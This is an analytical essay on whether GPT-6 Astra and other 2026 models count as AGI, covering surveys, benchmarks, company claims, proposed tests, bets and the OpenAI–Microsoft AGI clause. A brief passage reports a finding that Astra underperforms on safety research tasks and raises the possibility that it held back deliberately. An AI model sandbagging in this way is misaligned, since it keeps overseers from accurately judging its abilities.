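Some of the evidence is also out of date. The verdict on learning new skills is based on the best entry in a 2025 competition, which solved 24% of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, Google's Gemini Deep Think has since scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Aguilera Briones says the DAF-AGI verdicts apply only to the systems in its sources from 2024 and 2025.

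### What surveys of researchers show

The best-known survey figures come from Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116.

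The researchers' forecast was 69 years later when they were asked about occupations instead of tasks, even though an occupation is made up of tasks and machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. If wording can change the answer that much, we shouldn't read 2047 as settled expert opinion about AGI, a term that appeared in neither question.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence did use the term in a survey it published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about methods, so a respondent could have answered "unlikely" because they expected AGI to need a new idea that would arrive the following year.

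Neither survey asked researchers to place an existing model on a scale, so neither measures how much they disagree about current systems. Both are too old to cover the models of 2026. A new survey would need to supply a definition, because respondents would otherwise use their own. Todd mentions that only about 70% of people at the largest AI conference seemed to know what "AGI" stands for.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

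In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described what he called essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. People who understand these words keep disagreeing about how to apply them. One reason is that the words express approval as well as describe, so calling a country democratic is partly a way of praising it. Another is that the things being praised have several parts, which people rank differently. One person may care most about fair elections and another about equal influence between elections. Gallie thought such disputes could be reasonable and still never end.

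AGI fits this description fairly well. Calling a system AGI compliments its developer, the term covers many abilities, and the rival sides know that others use it differently. Gallie also expected the rivals to accept a common original example. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. Human beings are the obvious candidate, and Chen and colleagues call them paradigm examples of general intelligence, though they concede that some people deny that even humans are generally intelligent.

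Even if the concept is essentially contested, many of the disputes about particular models are not.

| Question | Could evidence settle it? |
|---|---|
| Can a model manage a project that lasts several weeks? | yes, by letting it try many of them |
| Do its high scores carry over to unfamiliar tasks? | yes, by changing the tasks |
| How much practice does it need to learn a new skill? | yes, by measuring it |
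| Does slow learning make it less intelligent? | no |
| Can excellent mathematics make up for a poor memory? | no |
| Should we compare it with specialists or with ordinary adults? | no |
| Does it matter how it produces its answers? | no |

Evidence can still help indirectly with the last four questions. If models with poor memories turned out to be unable to hold any job for a month, fewer people would want to let skill at mathematics make up for poor memory. Stating a purpose helps even more. Someone predicting job losses should compare models with specialists because, as Todd points out, employers hire specialists for most jobs. Ordinary adults are the better comparison for someone who wants to know whether machines now share a trait that all people have. These two people could give the same model different levels without disagreeing about anything.

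Tests will not settle other disagreements. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because it would require modelling a kind of system that mathematics cannot adequately model. It criticises the methods of the benchmarks cited against it, and rules out AGI on theoretical grounds whatever the scores. At the other extreme, *AGI is Here* holds that models have already passed the bar, so a new model's failures would be no reason to withdraw the claim.

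## Has wide use of GPT-6 Astra brought agreement?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president called it the start of the AGI era. Critics objected the same day. By early December, the two sides showed little sign of having moved closer, even on questions that evidence can settle. That counts against the idea that wide use brings agreement, but three months is too short to test some of the disputed abilities, and newer models drew attention away from Astra before anyone could finish testing it.

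### What OpenAI and Nvidia claimed

Greg Brockman made his claim at a press briefing before the launch. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a news report in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and ended by telling reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft, and that he now thought of AGI as more of a mission or a "spiritual concept".

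He also predicted that when people look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created, the answer will be "about this time", and "it might be about this model" (quoted in full in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He was less specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, where he said it might be the previous model, Astra or the next one, but that somewhere among them "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold".

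Brockman was predicting what other people will come to accept, not judging what Astra can do. His prediction could come true even if Astra fell short, for example if enough people adopted the date OpenAI suggested. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, calls the prediction a historical claim and therefore harder to falsify. That is a fair description of the part about "the AGI era", which has no test. The remark about most people's thresholds is easier to check, since researchers could survey people on whether a model had crossed theirs.

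Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was blunter, posting "AGI has arrived" on 6 September and congratulating OpenAI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's data centre campus there.

Huang had made much the same claim six months earlier, according to Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026). TechSpot reports that in March he pointed to the success of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. If AGI had already been achieved by then, it did not arrive with Astra's release in September. On an earnings call between the two claims, he dismissed the milestone as senseless.

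Others at OpenAI were more guarded. Shortly before the launch, the chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. According to The Next Web, OpenAI announced Astra on its official account with benchmark scores and did not mention AGI. Huxiu reports that one OpenAI executive said AGI would come by the end of the year, another said the company was 80% of the way there, and a third said AGI had become a spiritual concept.

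On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common. The two men's statements are compatible, although The Next Web presents them as opposite readings of the same model. Someone who believed that AGI had arrived could see its arrival as the best reason to slow down.

### The objections

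Within hours of the launch, Gary Marcus (2026) published *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, which he labelled very tentative. He accepted that Astra looked impressive and was probably a genuine advance, but thought the key question was how robust its abilities were. He expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer, and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He complained that enthusiasts had received early access and sceptics had not, and predicted that the initial excitement would fade, as it had with earlier models.

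He was harsher about Huang three days later. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He promised to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Walsh's standard is much stricter than Competent AGI, which requires matching the median skilled adult on most tasks. Failing one such trivial task would show that Astra doesn't match people at everything, but would hardly affect its place on the Levels of AGI scale unless we treat a level as the minimum performance required on every task.

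Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions. OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and The Next Web reports that Brockman was relying on this wording. Johnson asks smarter than which humans, at what, and with what tools and memory. She does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Taken strictly, her reason supports withholding judgement rather than answering no. Wide use of Astra can't answer her objection, because people who use the model learn about its abilities but not about what "AGI" should mean.

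ARC Prize had the most favourable evidence and called Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On efficiency, its staff had predicted that AI systems would keep needing more actions than people to work out a new game. With the adapter that preserved its reasoning, Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the median player who finished the level. But the definition also requires the ability to acquire *any* skill, and the games are closed puzzles with fixed rules and goals.

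Forrester, a research and consulting firm, accuses sceptics of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. ARC Prize did not do this, because it said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The accusation fits Marcus somewhat better. He helped develop the 100-point definition in a project led by Dan Hendrycks, but answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet instead. Forrester considers several of those tasks closer to superintelligence.

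Forrester declared that AGI was here but "just barely competent". To its credit, it used criteria it had published in August 2025, which require a system to learn by itself, collaborate, and build its own tools. Astra clearly builds tools, since it wrote small programs to solve the ARC-AGI-3 games. Forrester says that Astra learns by itself, but only within one session, and that its collaboration is weak. Forrester's "competent" is also a different level from "competent" in Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI. A system reaches Forrester's level by working effectively *within a specific domain* under close supervision. Levels of AGI would class a system that could do only that as narrow, however good it was.

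Huxiu also concludes from this disagreement that AGI cannot have arrived, because a real arrival would have ended the argument. That inference would be reasonable if everyone used the same definition and had seen the same evidence, but neither is true of Astra. The same reasoning would also wrongly imply that the Wright brothers had not flown until their doubters were convinced.

### How much the speakers' interests matter

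Most of the people who say AGI is here gain if others believe them. OpenAI sells Astra. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web, and Huang promised in his post that 400,000 more Nvidia processors were coming online. Crusoe has been raising about $3 billion, and "the birthplace of AGI" is more attractive to lenders than an ordinary data centre. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, while one cryptocurrency executive called Huang the "most credible referee".

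The doubters have interests too. Marcus has a public bet about AI progress with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. ARC Prize is planning a fourth benchmark, which would attract less attention if the third had already detected AGI. Even Forrester, which takes a middle position, is advertising a report to its clients.

A speaker's interest should affect how much we trust a claim that rests on their word alone, though it doesn't make the claim false. Huang offered no test result or definition, so his post is evidence that Astra is an AGI only if he would have been less likely to write it if Astra were not one. Suppose there was a 90% chance that he would post it if Astra was an AGI and an 80% chance if it was not. By Bayes' rule, the post would then raise the odds that Astra is an AGI by an eighth (0.9/0.8 = 1.125). His claim in March, about much weaker systems, suggests that the two chances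 are close.

ARC Prize's scores depend much less on anyone's motives, because it publishes its testing code and reports results from both harnesses side by side. Marcus's praise also deserves some weight, since he is one of the field's best-known critics. But he has some stake in Astra's success, because it writes compact symbolic descriptions of the games it plays, which he sees as vindicating an approach he has championed for nearly a decade.

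### Astra and the proposed tests of AGI

A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Apart from ARC-AGI-3, its main figures come from recent benchmarks:

| Test | What the system has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
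| OSWorld 2.0 | operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | do professional work | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | complete tasks by typing commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | answer expert-level academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | automate workflows | 41.4% |

No score on any of these benchmarks is agreed to mark a system as an AGI, so Astra can't strictly pass or fail them. Its scores range from 41.4% to 97.6%, which probably reflects uneven abilities, but the percentages alone don't establish that. Its 41.4% on AutomationBench would be excellent if skilled adults would score 30%, and poor if they would score 90%.

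AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for two older proposals, one of which is Turing's imitation game. Results from an older model are weaker evidence about a new one than they seem. Experiments with GPT-4.5 showed that success in the game depends on the model's instructions as well as its ability. Astra is far more capable, but somebody would still have to run the test to know how it would do.

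The other is the Lovelace test, from 2001, which a machine passes by producing something that its designers can't explain from its design. This made sense for programs that people wrote line by line. But developers can rarely trace how a modern language model arrived at a particular sentence, so a strict judge might have to pass models that nobody would call general. Marcus treated a similar lack of understanding as a flaw when he complained on launch day that outsiders know little about how Astra works.

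Using evidence from other models is also hard to reconcile with a principle AGI Society applies elsewhere in the same comparison. A more capable internal model produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and the society warns that abilities shown across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra.

The society notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. A few of the tests it lists would need a robot. In the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Levels of AGI leaves out physical tasks, so missing results on those tests wouldn't affect Astra's level. Missing evidence about jobs matters more. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed testing machines on the work people are paid to do, which is close to the definition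 in OpenAI's charter. At the end of October, EconoTimes still considered it an open question whether Astra met that definition, and OpenAI had not reported a GDPval score, which might help answer it.

The pass mark in Marcus's bet is eight of the ten tasks. On the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI system had succeeded at any of them.

### Opinion since the launch

Shane Legg's view is the most relevant to the Levels of AGI scale because he co-wrote it. In mid-September he told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Legg works for a competitor of OpenAI that has an interest in not being second to AGI, but others can check his reason. The essay that launched the institute, which he directs with Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, notes that today's systems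 still fail at some basic tasks.

Calling a claim of AGI "premature" does not assign Astra a level, however. The essay defines AGI as a system with *all* the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which is far more than Competent AGI requires. Legg could therefore consistently think that Astra matched the median skilled adult on most tasks and still say that AGI had not been achieved. The essay also predicts that the remaining gaps will close soon, so in hindsight Brockman and Legg may turn out to have differed by only a year or two on when AGI arrived.

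A month after the launch, independent researchers still doubted that Astra's record scores reflected general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, published on 8 October, reports their warnings that the scores depended on heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism does not fit ARC-AGI-3 very well, because the adapter changed what Astra could remember, not how it was prompted. It may well apply to other benchmarks.

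The best independent evidence about Astra at work supports the doubters. Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, and even Astra fell well short of what the organisation expects of its staff. This partly answers Marcus's question about open-ended tasks, roughly as he expected. But the assignments came from one small research group, so we can learn little from them about how Astra would do the work of accountants or film editors.

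Individual users have also reported successes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described several experiments on his weblog, including having Astra generate running routes for him. In November, *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlighted a finding that Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. This finding is ambiguous evidence about Astra's level. It counts against Astra if the model couldn't do the tasks, but if Astra could have done them and held back, users would be underrating it, and better elicitation might reveal the difference.

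Views do seem to have been close on one point from the beginning. In September, Marcus, ARC Prize, Forrester and Bauschard all accepted that Astra was a real advance and accepted its ARC-AGI-3 scores, including the difference between the two harnesses. People quickly accepted the narrow result but kept arguing about what it meant more broadly, as they had with Deep Blue and AlphaFold 2.

It is harder to establish how far opinion on the broad claim has moved. News articles that quote a few experts can't measure it, and even a proper survey would need to be large. If 30 out of 100 experts called Astra an AGI in September and 40 out of a different 100 did so in December, the margin of error on the change would be about 13 percentage points, so the rise could be chance. Asking the same experts both times would be better, if the survey defined AGI and named the exact model.

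### How much can three months show?

Users find some failures of a popular model almost at once, because so many people try it in its first weeks. Walsh predicted failures of this kind. If there are trivial tasks at which Astra does worse than an eight-year-old, three months is ample time for users to find them.

Three months can show much less about long tasks. The losses at the AI-run shop in San Francisco built up over four months, and anyone who put Astra in charge of a similar shop on the day of its release will not have four months of accounts until January 2027. It is also hard to judge in three months how well Astra learns from experience over a long period, which Todd lists among the most important things that models lack. On launch day, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) noted that it remained to be seen whether Astra could do advanced work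 in the real world without critical errors, and this is still unknown for work that takes several months.

People also need time to learn how to use a new model, and old habits can hide what it can do. During 2026, OpenAI's staff wrote instructions to teach its models how the company does things. Brockman told Stratechery that a number of these instructions made Astra perform worse, because it could often find better methods by itself. OpenAI noticed because it was comparing results, but a customer who reused last year's instructions without making such comparisons might conclude that Astra was disappointing.

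Brockman allowed a couple of years for his own prediction to come true, so the lack of agreement in December is no evidence against it. Siegler thinks the prediction is probably wrong, because there may never be a single moment at which everything changed.

### New models arrived first

By 19 November, 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had all come out. One issue of a weekly newsletter, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists all three. After several launches within two days, Willison wrote that it would "take a while to get a good read" on them.

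A new model changes which evidence people collect about GPT-6 Astra, though not what Astra could do in September. Users who switch stop finding the old model's weaknesses, and researchers have less reason to finish studying a model that few people still choose. Reports also become ambiguous, because "Astra" now refers to two models with different strengths. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the newer one more intelligent but worse in many practical ways. A complaint about Astra from December may therefore be about the newer model, which didn't exist in September.

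The most impressive evidence now concerns systems other than Astra. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. In February, the *Nature* essay had not credited any model with revolutionary discovery, its third tier. The proof makes it easier to argue that some AI systems have reached that tier. An expert who is persuaded by it might start saying that AGI is here without having changed their mind about Astra.

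Brockman's prediction allows for this because his range included the next model. It is more of a problem for anyone who hopes to settle levels one model at a time. If people need a year of use to agree on a model's level, and the company replaces its best model every three months, the model will always be three or four generations old by the time they agree.

Wide use can't show what level a model reached if the public never gets to use it, so people may never agree on the levels of some models. Gemini 4 Carbon went straight to the top of Artificial Analysis' index of model intelligence when Google announced it in late October, but Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *AI #192* that the public could not use it. OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Live Science.

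## Can a level be settled without waiting for wide use?

If new models arrive faster than users can agree on the levels of old ones, deciding sooner requires a deliberate procedure. Researchers have designed tests, bettors and forecasters have written down criteria in advance, and two companies once agreed to let a panel of experts decide.

### Legg's two-stage test

Shane Legg, who co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, described his own test for "minimal AGI" in the Google DeepMind podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He thought no system had reached this yet and gave a 50% chance that one would by 2028.

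In the first stage, testers give the system a large suite of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they know how well people typically do. A single failure ends the test. If the system passes everything, a team spends the second stage, a month or two or perhaps longer, searching for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. The team may look inside the system to find one. If it cannot find even one such task, Legg would accept the system as an AGI for practical purposes.

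Legg had outlined a looser version of the test in an earlier interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Testers would search for failures "with some effort", but he set no period for the search and did not mention access to the system's inner workings.

The second stage is meant to fit wide use into a couple of months. Fifty people working full time for two months put in about 16,000 hours, and a million users would exceed that by spending one minute each with the system. But most users aren't looking for weaknesses. A team can follow up a suspicious answer, repeat the task and give the same task to people. It can also study a model that will never be released to the public.

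The one-failure rule is very strict. If the suite has 3,000 tasks, and a wrong answer key or bad luck makes a deserving system fail one task in a thousand, the system will fail at least one task about 95% of the time. Most people would fail too, since attention lapses over thousands of tasks. Testers would need to repeat every failed task, and Legg doesn't say who would rule on whether each failure was genuine.

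That person would also have to rule on what people can typically do, which isn't always obvious. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has a market that resembles Legg's second stage, called *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to make egregious errors?* "Yes" wins if Marcus or somebody in his role can find three extremely obvious questions that an average teenager could certainly answer and a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. Traders have put the chance of "yes" at 43%. One commenter mentions Marcus's claim that a bright and patient seven-year-old can solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight discs. The solution takes at least 255 moves, and plenty of adults would probably make a mistake. Testers can settle such a dispute by giving the puzzle to a sample of people, preferably before they know whether the verdict on a system depends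 on it.

A team might also find no weaknesses because it isn't good at looking for them, and a developer that wanted to announce AGI would have a reason to hire such a team. One safeguard would be to first test the team on an older model whose weaknesses users already know. If the team finds 18 of 20 known weaknesses in two months, its failure to find any in the new model is good evidence about that model, but it would be very weak evidence if the team had found only five.

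Even an excellent team with two months to test a system can't observe how it would run a shop over four months. This is a serious gap, because Legg himself names learning new skills over an extended period as one of the main things the systems of 2025 could not do.

Passing would not place a system on the Levels of AGI scale either. Morris and colleagues consider Competent AGI the best match for Legg's definition, but a system could meet either definition without meeting the other. Most people can't read an X-ray, so a system that can't read one might still be a minimal AGI, but the scale would count radiology as a task on which it falls short of skilled adults. Conversely, a system that failed only at counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram, one of Legg's examples of a weakness, would not be a minimal AGI. It could easily be Competent or better, though, if a level requires success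 on most tasks.

### A benchmark that keeps growing

Morris and colleagues want a living benchmark, with a continuing search for new tasks and an agreed way of generating and accepting them. They think people from several organisations and disciplines should draw up the tasks, which is partly why they didn't propose a benchmark themselves. Because the benchmark would have no final version, every verdict would be provisional. A system rated Competent on the 2026 edition might need retesting on the next.

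A growing list also causes a problem when a level requires success on a set percentage of tasks. Suppose the requirement is 90% and a system succeeds on 950 out of 1,000 tasks. Testers then search for tasks it fails, find 100 and add them to the list. The system now succeeds on 950 out of 1,100, or 86%, and loses its level without getting any worse. The testers could avoid this by choosing new tasks before checking whether any system can do them, and by keeping the tasks they found by searching for failures on a separate list. Legg's rule doesn't have this problem, because one failure counts the same however long the list is.

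The two ideas would work better together. A broad benchmark with a required percentage could measure how much a system can do, and a team could then search for failures and report the worst gaps it found. The protocol that Burnell and colleagues published in 2026, with its private tasks and independent auditor, could supply much of the benchmark, but it doesn't include such a search.

### Ten tasks and a bet

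Another approach is to write down the criteria years ahead and wait. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 (*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*). They describe four of the tasks as things ordinary adults might be expected to do, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient humans can do, and the list seems to follow that order.

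| Standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert |
| The most proficient humans | write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

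Marcus had been proposing tasks of this kind since at least 2022, when he and Wadhwa challenged Musk over the future of AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). The bet with Brundage leaves out tasks that need a robot, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

If AI systems can do eight of the tasks, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Someone taking Brundage's side only for the money would need to be about 91% sure of winning. But both have promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so only the choice of charities depends on the result.

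A panel of judges acceptable to both sides will decide the bet. The judges may consult anyone and take months. They are to consider what was feasible by the deadline at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task, even if nobody had built such a system. Ten unrelated systems, one for each task, would not count, though the terms allow some tailoring. In these respects the bet follows quite closely the principle of judging potential rather than deployment.

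Marcus and Brundage agree that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. But success on fewer would be only weak evidence against Competent AGI. A system that did all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the hardest four. One that only matched the median skilled adult at everything might manage to convert the proofs, but it wouldn't produce Pulitzer-calibre books, screenplays of a similar standard or Nobel-calibre discoveries, so it would complete at most seven tasks. A reader raised a similar objection beneath the announcement, saying that such books, screenplays and discoveries would show substantially more than AGI.

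The only recent count comes from Marcus, one of the bettors. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, he put the count at zero as far as he knew, but the panel may disagree. Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are relevant to the task of learning new video games, and its formal version of the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task. Marcus and Brundage have since clarified that last task, after a discussion between the mathematician Daniel Litt and Ernest Davis, who first framed it. A system must now convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would get all 20 right only about 36% of the time, so the judges might have to fail a system that does the task very well.

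The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is harder to judge. A discovery counts only if it involved little or no human help, and a mathematician worked with Claude on that proof. The judges would also have to decide whether a proof in pure mathematics is a Nobel-calibre *scientific* discovery.

Forecasters initially favoured Marcus, with 54 of them giving him an 83% chance in January 2025 on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The same page listed a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would be able to convert arbitrary proofs. These figures are compatible, because the bet has an earlier deadline and requires at least two of the hardest tasks.

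Criteria like these can end an argument. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet against people who thought AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Two people accepted. Although Barnett and Besiroglu had made the offer together, Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu not until that December. A bettor can also pay and still believe that the tasks were easier than they had looked.

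Unless Marcus or Brundage concedes, the judges of their bet may not rule until well into 2028. By then, the public will have spent more than a year using any system released in 2026. The judges also don't have to say which model qualified first.

### Forecasting questions

A forecast that doesn't define AGI can't be scored fairly. The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, makes nine predictions for the following 12 months, the last of which is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it. The report grades its old predictions, and counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But without a definition, readers could disagree about whether "AGI 2027" came true.

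Lee contrasts that forecast with one by LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel used a definition that requires AI to surpass top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost, and its median date was 2050. Some of the 23-year gap may reflect different expectations about progress, but nobody can say how much because only one of the forecasts has a definition.

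The forecasting site Metaculus specifies tests in two questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Each question requires a single unified system to pass all of its tests.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver Loebner Prize | pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio |
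| Questions | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam | 90% on average across many academic subjects, and at least 75% in each |
| Other skills | explore every room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Physical work | none | assemble a complicated model car |

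The two-hour test is adversarial. The judges are instructed to ask interesting and difficult questions, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which mirrors the Metaculus question.

In December 2024, the median forecast for weakly general AI was October 2026. In February 2025, the median forecast for general AI was April 2030. By March 2026 it was September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the forecast page. The forecast for general AI moved more than two years later in about 13 months, even though models improved a great deal in that time.

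Precise rules have their own problems. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for chatbots, ended after 2019, so somebody would have to organise an equivalent test or decide that another one was close enough. The model car requirement is a bigger problem for judging AGI levels, because a system could outperform every person at every cognitive task and still not count as general AI until somebody connected it to a robot that could assemble the car. The date being forecast is also when the system has been devised, tested and publicly announced, so a company could have a qualifying system for a year before the date Metaculus records.

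Others suspect that the criteria are too easy. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the system that meets them will really be an AGI. The market's creator worries that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, might qualify. A handful of traders put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%. The market resolves on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI, the kind of personal judgement that Metaculus wrote its rules to avoid.

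### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI was judged to have attained AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI offered to license only some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. OpenAI's nonprofit board could determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI systems. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the wording from then on. OpenAI's charter defined AGI by "most economically valuable work", but Willison points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition.

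According to documents reported by The Information, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A sum of money is easier to check than intelligence, but the test was the *ability* to generate the profits. If OpenAI had declared AGI before earning them, someone would have had to judge a business forecast. A very profitable system could also have met the test while still being narrow.

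In October 2025 the companies added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) listed what depended on the panel's verdict:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, although the payments would now be spread over a longer period.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
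- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner, so the companies had already switched part of the agreement to fixed dates.

The panel was better than leaving the decision to OpenAI, which stood to gain from declaring AGI. But the experts could only verify a declaration, so OpenAI still controlled when the question came up. The announcement did not name the experts, set a deadline, describe the evidence they would see or publish the definition they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed.

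Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a cap on the total. If the panel had verified AGI, the payments would have ended, but they were still running when the companies rewrote the agreement, so the panel never did.

OpenAI and Microsoft had good lawyers and several years to find a workable test of AGI. They tried the board's judgement, a profit figure and an expert panel, and then chose fixed dates. They had trouble finding a definition that was both easy to apply and about what they meant by AGI. Siegler takes this history as a sign that nobody could ever agree on a definition, which goes too far, since the parties did agree on the $100 billion profit figure. The history also doesn't establish that nobody should ever attach large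 consequences to a contested label. The companies said fixed dates gave them more certainty, but OpenAI also gained the freedom to sell all its products through other cloud providers, which it might have wanted however clear the definition had been.

The stakes probably made this harder. Researchers can ordinarily leave a borderline case undecided, but under a contract someone has to decide it, which gives the parties a reason to argue over every unclear word. The stakes may also have discouraged careless claims about AGI. While the clause was in force, Greg Brockman would have had good reason to hesitate before welcoming reporters to "the AGI era".

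### Which procedures could replace wide use?

Any of the tests could show early that a system has not reached a level. Showing early that it has is harder, and Legg's second stage comes closest. If testers first measured human performance, checked that the team was good at finding failures and set the rule for counting them, a two-month search that found no failures would be better evidence than two months of scattered user reports. Such a search could replace wide use for tasks that take hours or days, but not for work that lasts several months.

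The bet and the forecasting questions mostly move the dispute to the choice of criteria. Someone who thinks AGI requires efficient learning won't change their mind because a system wrote an excellent screenplay. Aguilera Briones's DAF-AGI procedure can help people compare definitions, but it can't make them agree on one. It is still better to have this argument early, because people who choose criteria in 2024 don't know which company's model will meet them first, and anyone who later wants different criteria has to say so openly.

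A panel can decide what happens next even if people still disagree about whether a level has been reached. The 1973 ruling on the ENIAC patent, for example, ended the legal fight, but people kept arguing about which computer came first. If OpenAI's panel had ruled that AGI had been reached, the payments to Microsoft could have stopped while researchers continued to disagree about whether it had.

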